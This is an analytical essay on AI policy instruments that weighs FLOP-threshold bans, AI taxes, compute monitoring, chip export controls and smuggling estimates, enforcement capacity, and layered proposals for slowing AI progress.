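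A ban on training models above a FLOP limit treats all private developers alike, but lawmakers might exempt government or military laboratories. The government would then escape its own rule, and an exempt laboratory could still produce a dangerous model. In the EU, the ban's proportionality would depend heavily on whether licensing or testing could achieve nearly the same safety. In the United States, a claim that the ban is a bill of attainder would probably fail, because the ban would apply only to future training and any developer could comply by training smaller models. The claim would be much stronger if the law also barred everyone who had already trained a large model from ever working in AI.

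Procedure matters most when an order names a specific company, because the company then has the least protection from other sources. The ban on bills of attainder restricts legislatures, so it wouldn't help a company against an order from a government department. The company would have to rely on its right to a hearing and on the limits of the department's authority. In an emergency, courts may allow the hearing to come after the order. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave Kaspersky about two months to respond before making its directive final, while the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic took effect immediately.

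*Kaspersky* and the TikTok rulings would only partly support an act of Congress that banned one AI company from training models. A permanent ban with no way to regain permission would leave the company with far less than Kaspersky or TikTok kept. It would resemble the old laws that excluded people from a profession, although Tatel warned against treating companies like people here. He reasoned that a company with a damaged reputation loses money, but does not lose the standing among neighbours and fellow citizens that a person can.

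### Public support for AI taxes and limits

Public support can also help make a rule legitimate. Ramzanali cites polls in which majorities of Americans favour new taxes on AI, and notes that several specific taxes are popular as well.

| Sponsor and date | Respondents | What the question proposed | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 270, October 2026 | Registered voters in presidential battleground states | New taxes on AI and big tech companies | 64% |
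| Working Families Power, June 2026 | Working-class voters | Taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers | 69% |

The five-point difference doesn't show that people prefer the narrower tax, because the polls surveyed different groups and the Working Families Power question mentioned a popular use for the money. Ramzanali doesn't give the sample sizes, but with 1,000 respondents the margin of error would be about three points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce either majority. The wording is a bigger problem, because few respondents would expect to pay either tax. The answers therefore show support for taxing other people, which is what worried Buchanan and Congleton. A fairer question about a token tax would be whether people would accept a 10% increase in the price of their own chatbot subscription.

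Evidence on bans is harder to interpret. In September 2026 the advocacy group Public Citizen published a collection of polls titled *Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately*. Ramzanali says the polls show broad support for regulating AI, worry about jobs and opposition to building data centres. Someone could hold all three views without wanting a ban on AI, or on any particular class of training run.

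## What can be monitored and enforced

Even a popular rule has little effect if the government can't tell whether companies obey it. How hard a rule is to enforce depends on what officials have to observe, how many parties they have to watch, and how much harm a single undetected violation can do.

| Level | What officials must observe | Whom they must watch | Typical cost of one undetected violation |
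|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whole economy | Electricity use or chip purchases | Thousands of businesses | A little lost revenue |
| 2. Whole AI sector | Sales of AI services, or token counts | Every seller, and companies that run their own models | A little lost revenue |
| 3. Class set by a criterion | Whether a run or a company meets the test | Everyone who could meet it | Small for a missing report, possibly enormous for a forbidden run |
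| 4. Case decided individually | The facts of each case | Applicants and companies under review | One wrong decision |
| 5. Named target | Whether one company obeys | That company | The whole purpose of the order |

The last column depends on force as well as breadth. A levy can tolerate some evasion, since a government that fails to collect 2% of the tax still has the other 98%. A ban on dangerous training runs may fail because of a single run. Suppose such a ban applies to five companies, and each has a 2% chance per year of carrying out a forbidden run undetected. The chance of at least one such run in ten years is:

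1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

To bring this below 5%, the yearly chance for each company would have to fall to about 0.1%. Officials would also have to watch for anyone beyond the five companies who could secretly assemble enough chips.

For a levy, officials mainly need to make evasion unprofitable. If *p* is the chance that they catch an evader, who then owes the tax plus a fine, a company that cares only about money will pay when:

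fine > unpaid tax × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If officials catch 5% of evaders, the fine has to exceed 19 times the unpaid tax to deter evasion. If electricity companies report meter readings directly and officials catch 80%, a fine of just over a quarter of the unpaid tax is enough. This favours an electricity tax over a token tax, because the seller of AI services usually keeps the token count itself. The advantage disappears for a data centre that generates its own power.

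An order that names its target is usually the easiest to check. Customers noticed within hours that Anthropic had turned off its two models in June 2026. But an order to withdraw a model would achieve little if the developer had already published the model's parameters, because nobody can recall it afterwards (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

### Why regulators focus on computing power

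Much of the case for regulating AI through computing power comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They identify four properties that make it attractive to regulators:

- It is detectable, because large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable, because a government can keep physical chips away from someone.
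- It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and operations.
- Its supply is concentrated, because a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of the chips and of the machines that make them.

Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control than computing power because people can easily share them. Sastry and colleagues argue that controlling computing power could help governments see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. They recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, partly to protect privacy. This is a reason to monitor at level three, even though a tax at level one is easier to meter.

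They also warned in 2024 that better algorithms, small but dangerous specialised models, and evasion would limit this approach. Better algorithms have already weakened FLOP thresholds. Some of the four properties have held up better than others.

Training is becoming somewhat harder to detect because developers can now spread a run across distant computers. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold. It is unclear whether these methods can scale to match the largest runs, so for now they mostly threaten the enforcement of rules with very low compute limits, like the draft treaty's.

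Even in a single data centre, officials may struggle to tell what the chips are being used for. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would be 0.15% of the power in a 100-megawatt data centre. An electricity meter for the whole site therefore works well for taxing electricity but can't identify a training run of that size.

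Software that analyses power, network traffic and chip activity does better. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But if 50 of 1,000 large computing jobs are training runs, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, about half its flags will be wrong. On average, it will flag 47.5 training runs and 47.5 other jobs. Researchers also haven't systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to fool them.

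The quantities can be measured in principle, but regulators mostly rely on developers' own figures. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

The concentration of chip supply has weakened least. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will remain three to four years behind through 2030. China might progress faster than expected, but a regime that relies on a few chip suppliers can probably keep working for several more years.

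### Which hardware mechanisms are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring or restricting AI chips, based on a review of published work rather than new tests. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious assessment. The table gives examples from each group and the instruments they would suit.

| Readiness | Examples | Instruments they would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, trade data, physical inspections | Electricity taxes, reporting duties, export controls |
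| Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks by software | Export controls and licences |
| Needs research and development | FLOP meters on chips, proof of training, off-switches | Licences and bans above a FLOP threshold |
| Speculative | Training runs that several parties must jointly unlock, networking limits built into chips | International treaties |

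The mechanisms that are ready mostly suit instruments that can tolerate errors. A ban on one class of training run needs much better evidence, and the tools that might provide it are not yet usable.

Location checks are the closest to wide use. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Nvidia had built location verification technology by December 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). In March 2026 a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks for exported chips. A location check could show that a chip hadn't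 moved to China, but not who was using it or for what.

A meter on the chip could count FLOP directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they are meant for debugging, so they would do little to stop an owner from falsifying the count. A secure version would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. A government that started in 2026 could therefore not rely on such meters until about 2032 at the earliest, and older chips without them would still be in use.

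Proof of training works more like an audit. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, and an inspector repeats parts of the run to check that they produce the recorded results. If 5% of the recorded segments were false, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this only tests the runs that a developer declares, so inspectors would need another way to discover a run on chips they didn't know about.

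Off-switches would make a chip stop or slow down unless an authority kept renewing its licence. Ansari argues that such devices needn't withstand every attack, as long as defeating them costs a company more than complying and any tampering by a government leaves evidence. It is harder to answer the political objection that a country importing American chips would have to accept that someone abroad could shut down its data centres.

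### Chip export controls and products below the limit

US controls on chip exports began in October 2022 with a rule that covered a chip only if it met several technical conditions at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. These used basically the same chips as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so Nvidia could legally sell them to China.

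The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the rule a year later to better achieve its national security aims. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted that chip too, in April 2025. Together, these have the arithmetic power of only about 224,000 H100s. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for answering users' queries, which depends heavily on memory speed.

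Each time, Nvidia reduced the quantity that the rule measured and kept much of what made the chip valuable. This was legal, and a company could respond to a FLOP threshold the same way. Suppose crossing the threshold costs a developer $20 million in audits and delays. A developer planning a run 10% above it would shrink the run if the extra computing was worth less than that, although the slightly smaller model would be almost as dangerous.

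Economists have found similar threshold avoidance in the labour market. In France, several costly obligations have applied to firms with 50 or more employees, and far more firms report 49 employees than 50. A cluster of training runs just below a FLOP threshold would suggest that developers were avoiding it. But regulators could see the cluster only if developers also had to report runs below the threshold. A cheap reporting duty with a lower threshold would therefore help officials judge whether a stricter rule was working.

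In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its export policy for some chips and measured more of their features. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of exports to China of chips with less than 21,000 units of total processing performance and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its sales to American customers.

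### How many chips reach China illegally

Chip smuggling is harder to measure than legal redesigns. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the period to the end of 2025 and compared its estimate with one by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk. Both newer estimates count chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power.

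| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted shipments | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
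| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears because they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate largely on the CNAS method. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If 200,000 of the chips in known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%. Epoch AI considers both rates plausible.

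Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such gaps can arise without smuggling, for example when countries record goods in transit differently, but this one is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

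Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power. The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers, since smuggled chips were only part of the supply and often cost more. The same leakage would be far more serious for a ban on large training runs. One alleged smuggling case in Epoch AI's list involved about 10,000 H100s. At the 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip assumed earlier, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine and a half months.

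Two alleged schemes account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Courts haven't tested most of these allegations, but if the pattern is real, officials could prevent much of the smuggling by catching a few large operations early. So far, they have often caught them late. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a California case in which the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025 and prosecutors brought charges in August 2025. Investigators had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records.

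### Relocation and the November 2026 rule

Evasion of the chip controls takes four forms: staying below a limit, relabelling a transaction, splitting an activity into smaller parts, and relocating it. The A800 and H20 chips stayed below a limit, and false paperwork about a buyer is relabelling. Relocation may have been the simplest, because Chinese companies could rent computing power in other countries without importing a chip. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as new data centres there served Chinese customers.

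BIS responded to this with its November 2026 rule on data centres with Chinese customers. The rule's limit, equal to about 760 H100s, is low compared with what frontier training uses. A customer using that much compute would need more than a year for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule counts linked data centres together so that splitting compute between them doesn't avoid the limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also applies when a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips.

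BIS relies on suppliers for much of the monitoring. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters have to find out who a foreign data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter counts as knowing that it needs a licence. This saves BIS from investigating every data centre itself, but burdens many companies that have no Chinese customers. A rule aimed at a fairly small group of users can therefore require checks on a much larger group.

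The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS chose these countries because it considered the risk of diversion there unusually high. The controls have become broader as buyers found ways around them, and any narrow rule may need to do the same if its targets can move.

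The rule's legal basis is doubtful for much the same reason as that of the letter to Anthropic. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported the House bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. If a court found the rule unlawful, the route through rented computing could reopen, even if BIS monitored it well.

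### Staff, expertise and information

An instrument with few subjects can still need a large agency. Suppose tax officials audit 150 data centres a year and each audit takes two person-weeks. That is 300 person-weeks, or a year's work for six or seven people. A licensing agency that reviews 30 training runs a year, with ten experts spending two months on each, would need 50 full-time experts. It would also have to hire people who understand frontier models, and AI companies can usually pay them much more.

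| Instrument | Main staff | Information they need |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity or token tax | Tax auditors and some metering specialists | Meter readings, sales and token counts |
| Duty above a threshold | Analysts and lawyers | Training compute, revenue and incident reports |
| Licence for each run | AI researchers, security experts and lawyers | Test results and access to the model |
| Ban on a class of run | Inspectors, chip experts and investigators | Where large numbers of chips are and what they compute |
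| Named order | A small technical team and lawyers | Detailed evidence about one company or model |

BIS is an example of an agency whose duties have far outgrown its resources. CNAS reported in June 2025 that BIS had a total budget of $191 million, with about $55 million for export enforcement. Prosecutors allege that one group diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 45 times that enforcement budget. The White House had asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget to $313 million. CNAS argues that an increase would probably pay for itself, since several of the smuggling cases could each have led to penalties above $200 million.

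The agencies that study frontier models differ in their powers and resources. The EU's AI Office helps enforce binding duties, but Caputo questions how it will spread its scarce resources over all the models the AI Act might cover. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, so it can't insist on access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation grew out of an institute that also worked mostly through partnerships with companies. More staff would help all three run better tests, but the British and American bodies would still need new legal powers to enforce a licence or a ban.

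Insiders can give an agency some of the information it lacks. CNAS recommends rewards for people who report export violations, modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission that has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Rewards could work especially well for a ban on large training runs, because many employees would know about a forbidden run. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. The real chance could be much lower, because a company planning a secret run would tell as few people as possible, and only those it trusted.

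## Combining general and targeted instruments

A tax on AI services is fairly easy to collect but can't stop a dangerous training run, and a ban on large runs doesn't help workers who lose their jobs to models already on sale. A government worried about both problems will probably need more than one instrument. Tinbergen (1952) showed in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* that a government generally needs at least as many instruments as it has separate numerical targets. A policy with too few instruments is inconsistent, and one with too many is indeterminate, meaning that several different mixes would work.

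### Why one instrument rarely serves several aims

Suppose a government wants to cut the risk of catastrophic misuse by 18 points and job losses by 10 points. Each step of a limit on AI development lowers the misuse risk by 4 points and job losses by 1. Each step of a tax on AI use lowers the misuse risk by 1 point and job losses by 3. If *x* is the number of steps of the limit and *y* the number of steps of the tax, the government needs:

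4*x* + *y* = 18

*x* + 3*y* = 10

The solution is 4 steps of the limit and 2 of the tax. With the limit alone, the government could take 4.5 steps and fall far short on jobs, or take 10 steps and hold back AI development much more than it intended.

Having enough instruments doesn't guarantee a solution. A levy on chips and a levy on data-centre electricity both raise the price of computing, so they may affect the two harms in almost the same proportions and work like a single instrument. In practice, targets are often minimums, because few governments would object to saving more jobs than planned. One strong instrument can meet two minimums, but it will usually be stronger than one of them requires.

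Several instruments can also serve the same aim by covering each other's gaps. If two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. But tests that both rely on training compute will miss many of the same models.

### A proposal with four targets and three levers

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), the blogger felipecalerof proposed a layered system for three situations: strong evidence of catastrophic risk, mass unemployment, and a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that society can't adapt. He is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, but wants governments to have the means to impose one.

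His scheme has four targets (computing infrastructure, research and development, training, and deployment) and three levers (hard caps, taxes, and regulation). Regulation includes everything from licences to liability. The table fills in the combinations with instruments from his post and other proposals.

| Target | Hard cap | Tax | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A moratorium on data centres | A tax on their electricity | A minimum payment for reserved power |
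| Research and development (R&D) | A yearly limit on each company's R&D compute | A rising tax on R&D compute | A rule that only older models may assist AI research |
| Training | A limit on the FLOP in one run | A tax on runs above a threshold | A licence for large runs |
| Deployment | A limit on the tokens a company may process | A token tax | Tests before release |

He matches the lever to the harm, much as Weitzman's result suggests, with caps for catastrophic risks and taxes for wider social harms. He also matches the target to the source of the harm. A flat token tax barely affects misuse, for example, because most of that danger comes from how capable a model is and not from how widely people use it. His proposal has four layers:

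- a cap on the compute that each company may use for R&D in a year;
- a tax on R&D compute below the cap, with a rate that rises as the company approaches it;
- a cap on any single training run, so that a company can't put its whole allowance into one enormous model;
- a separate tax on deployment that rises with a model's capability, to slow job losses.

Suppose the R&D cap is 100 units of compute. The tax starts at 40 units, and the rate on each further unit rises steadily from zero to 100% at the cap. A company that uses 40 units pays no tax, one that uses 70 pays tax equal to the price of 7.5 units, and one that uses 100 pays tax equal to the price of 30. Small developers therefore avoid the tax, while large ones have a growing incentive to use less compute before they reach the cap.

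A company could earn a higher R&D cap with an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. This would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety. On the scale of generality, the caps and the R&D tax are at level three, and decisions on safety cases are at level four. The deployment tax is at level two if it applies to every model and at level three if weaker models are exempt.

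### The overhang argument

The proposal avoids short pauses because of overhang, which is progress that builds up in one part of AI development while a rule holds back another. During a pause on large training runs, chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, the same budget buys a more capable model than before, so capabilities rise unusually fast for a while.

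This matters most in what felipecalerof calls a critical window, when models are close enough to a dangerous ability for preparation to be especially useful but are not yet very dangerous. Suppose models would normally take 12 months to pass through the window, and a government pauses training for six months just before they reach it. If developers then advance at double speed until they catch up, models enter the window six months late but leave it on the original date, so the pause halves the time available inside it. A rule that halved the speed of progress throughout the window would extend that time to 24 months.

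This example is a worst case because he expects developers to recover only part of the lost time. A long slowdown also creates an overhang. As the forbidden level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, more companies and countries can reach it, and each has more to gain from breaking the rule. But over several years, weaker demand for chips might slow hardware progress and limit the overhang.

He accepts that a complete pause could still be right if harm jumps sharply at some level of capability, if preparation doesn't become much more useful as that level approaches, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation would take longer than a slowdown allows. These exceptions are large, because catastrophic misuse, one of the harms his caps are meant to prevent, could easily involve a sharp jump.

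A pause may also be worth more if developers spend it on safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that first devotes all its compute to safety, then resumes its original development path at the same pace. Because its total compute quadruples every year, a one-year delay reduces the share it needs for capability research from half to an eighth, leaving the rest available for safety research.

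In one version of this plan, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers receive no services for the first two years. These figures come from a scenario based on other forecasters' judgements, not from measurements. The plan also needs a rule that holds the laboratory to its original pace after the pause. The 2023 call for a six-month pause didn't spell out such a rule.

### Weak points in the layers

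An R&D cap is attractive partly because R&D seems to use about ten times as much compute as final training runs. That ratio comes mainly from one estimate, for OpenAI in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. Total R&D compute spending is therefore about 10, 8 and 4 times the spending on final runs, respectively.

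These figures measure spending, not FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If OpenAI's final runs were twice as efficient as its other R&D, they would account for about 17.5% of its FLOP, and the ratio would be less than 6 to 1. Most compute would still go to other R&D, but regulators shouldn't rely on a ratio of 10 to 1 when they set the caps.

It is less clear that a cap would slow the discovery of better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models and found that about half would have been possible even if no developer could use more than eight H100 chips. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A company with a yearly allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP could repeat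 them about 2.5 million times a year.

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, which leaves out failed experiments and secret work at the largest companies. The compute used for the more demanding innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap may have more effect in future. Even so, Barnett concludes that caps probably need to be combined with other measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes one such combination, which bans large training runs, moves big clusters of chips into monitored data centres and restricts research that would undermine the ban. This covers more of what a cap alone would miss, but it also restricts academics and small companies.

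Company caps also affect the leaders first. If a leader is at the cap of 100 units and a competitor uses 40 but grows by 50% a year, the competitor will reach the cap in about 2.3 years. More companies would then be close to dangerous capabilities. Companies might also split up to avoid the rules. In the earlier tax example, a company that split into two using 50 units each would pay tax equal to the price of fewer than 2 units in total, instead of 30, so the law would have to count related companies together.

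R&D compute is harder to audit than one large run because it is spread over many experiments. An auditor could subtract the compute used for customers from the company's total, but a small error in the customer figure can hide a significant amount of R&D. Suppose a company has 100 units and reports that 60 went to customers, when the true figure was 54. Its R&D used 46 units, 15% more than the 40 the auditor would calculate. The cap on single runs helps because a company would find it harder to disguise a huge training run as customer use.

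AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a different solution to some of these problems. The proposal would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish most of the safety work, which would discourage them from hiding capability research in it. Auditors with employee-level access would check how companies divide their compute.

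These percentages would apply to followers as well as leaders, and a government would struggle to use them against one company it disliked. But if a company's total compute quadrupled, its 5% for capabilities would quadruple too, whereas a fixed cap would stay the same until officials raised it. AI Futures Project acknowledges that constant percentages gain most of their extra time at fairly low capability levels, when the time is less useful.

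The deployment tax is limited by companies' ability to switch to untaxed open models. If a company can do a job for $100 with a commercial model or for $120 with an untaxed open model on its own chips, a tax of more than 20% will make it switch. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that new frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. A high tax might therefore delay the use of a new capability by only a few months.

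### A choice for job displacement

Job displacement happens when employers use AI, so instruments that apply to its use or to employers address the harm more directly than limits on training.

| Instrument | Level | Effect | Legitimacy | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tax on AI services | 2 | Raises money for workers | Also charges employers who keep their staff | Sales records, but self-hosted models can escape |
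| Tax that rises with capability | 2 or 3 | May slow replacement more selectively | Fair if capable models replace more workers | Needs a reliable measure of capability |
| Duty on large employers to report AI-related layoffs | 1 | Provides evidence | A mild duty on all large employers | Employers may misstate the cause |
| Cap on R&D compute | 3 | Slows future models only | Developers pay for employers' decisions | Hard to audit |
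| Order against one developer | 5 | Employers switch to another model | Hard to justify | Easy |

A low tax on AI won't save many jobs. Suppose a worker costs $80,000 a year and an AI system could do the same work for $20,000. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax, which would add $600 to the cost of the AI system. The employer would still save $59,400 by replacing the worker, and the tax would have to reach 300% to remove the saving. It would matter mainly where AI is barely cheaper than a person. The office of Rep. Greg Casar argues that his bill's tax would save jobs by helping to cancel out a tax break for automation, but at its starting rates of 2% and 3% the effect would probably be small.

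If taxable AI sales were $200 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough to give 300,000 displaced workers $20,000 each. A sensible first mix therefore combines a low flat tax on AI services, including those that businesses buy, with a duty on large employers to report AI-related layoffs. The tax revenue would go to displaced workers. If millions of people lost their jobs, the government would also need money from broader taxes.

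This mix has a political advantage in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, though the reporting duty would probably need a separate bill.

The tax should rise with capability only if the evidence supports it. If job losses rise with total AI use, regardless of the model, the government should keep the flat tax and raise its rate. If they occur mostly where employers use the most capable models, the government should tax the use of those models more and exempt weaker ones. If employers avoid the tax by running open models themselves, the government should tax that use too or rely more on general taxes.

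The tax should end if workers in jobs exposed to AI do no worse than similar workers elsewhere for, say, two years. If unemployment rises by 3 percentage points among workers in exposed jobs and by 2 among similar workers elsewhere, AI might explain 1 point at most. H.R. 10044 would help supply this evidence. PRIA reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for federal statistics on AI and work.

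### A choice for catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse includes using a model to develop a biological weapon or to attack a power grid. A token tax would be nearly useless against it, because an attacker would be willing to pay a few more dollars. An R&D cap could delay dangerous models, but it would also delay many useful ones and be hard to audit. The cap makes more sense as a reserve measure than as the first response.

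A duty to test models above a compute threshold applies to the developers most likely to build dangerous models, and it treats competitors alike. But it doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model that fails, so officials also need the power to refuse release. They should publish their criteria, give written reasons and allow appeals. For dangerous models that get past both measures, the government needs an emergency power to issue orders to named companies. A small levy on the covered developers could pay for the testing staff.

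In the earlier invented example, the threshold covered 8 of 10 dangerous runs. If tests identify 90% of those, officials can stop an average of 7.2 dangerous models before release. If officials discover half of the remaining 2.8 in time to issue an order, the combined system stops 8.6. The tests must come before the developer publishes the parameters, because an order can't recall a published model.

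| Evidence | Change |
|---|---|
| A model below the threshold proves dangerous | Widen the testing duty by lowering the threshold or adding a capability test |
| Dangerous abilities advance faster than safeguards | Tighten the system with a cap on single runs, then on R&D compute |
| One type of model repeatedly proves harmless | Narrow the duty by exempting that type |
| A withdrawn model passes independent tests after a repair | End the order |
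| Officials can't justify an order again after 30 days | Let the order expire |

Narrowing a rule should require more evidence than widening it. One dangerous model below the threshold is enough to show that the rule has a gap. But if officials test 40 models of one type and find none dangerous, up to about 7% of models of that type could still be dangerous, at the 95% confidence level.

A cap on R&D compute needs its own conditions for ending, since a rival country may catch up while it is in force. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, and proposes relaxing the American limits if China speeds up. In Gan's scenario, safety research must cut the danger about 57-fold to meet a monthly risk limit. That would take at least 17.2 months even if all compute went to safety, and the deadline allows 30 months for all of development.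 If safety research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, so the government would have to give up either the risk limit or the deadline.

Officials may also react too slowly. To address this, felipecalerof suggests an automatic trigger that tightens limits when, for example, the share of compute going to AI-assisted research passes a set level. Automatic triggers are safer for tightening limits than for lifting them. A false alarm would cause some delay, which officials could correct, but they might not be able to undo the harm from a limit lifted by mistake.
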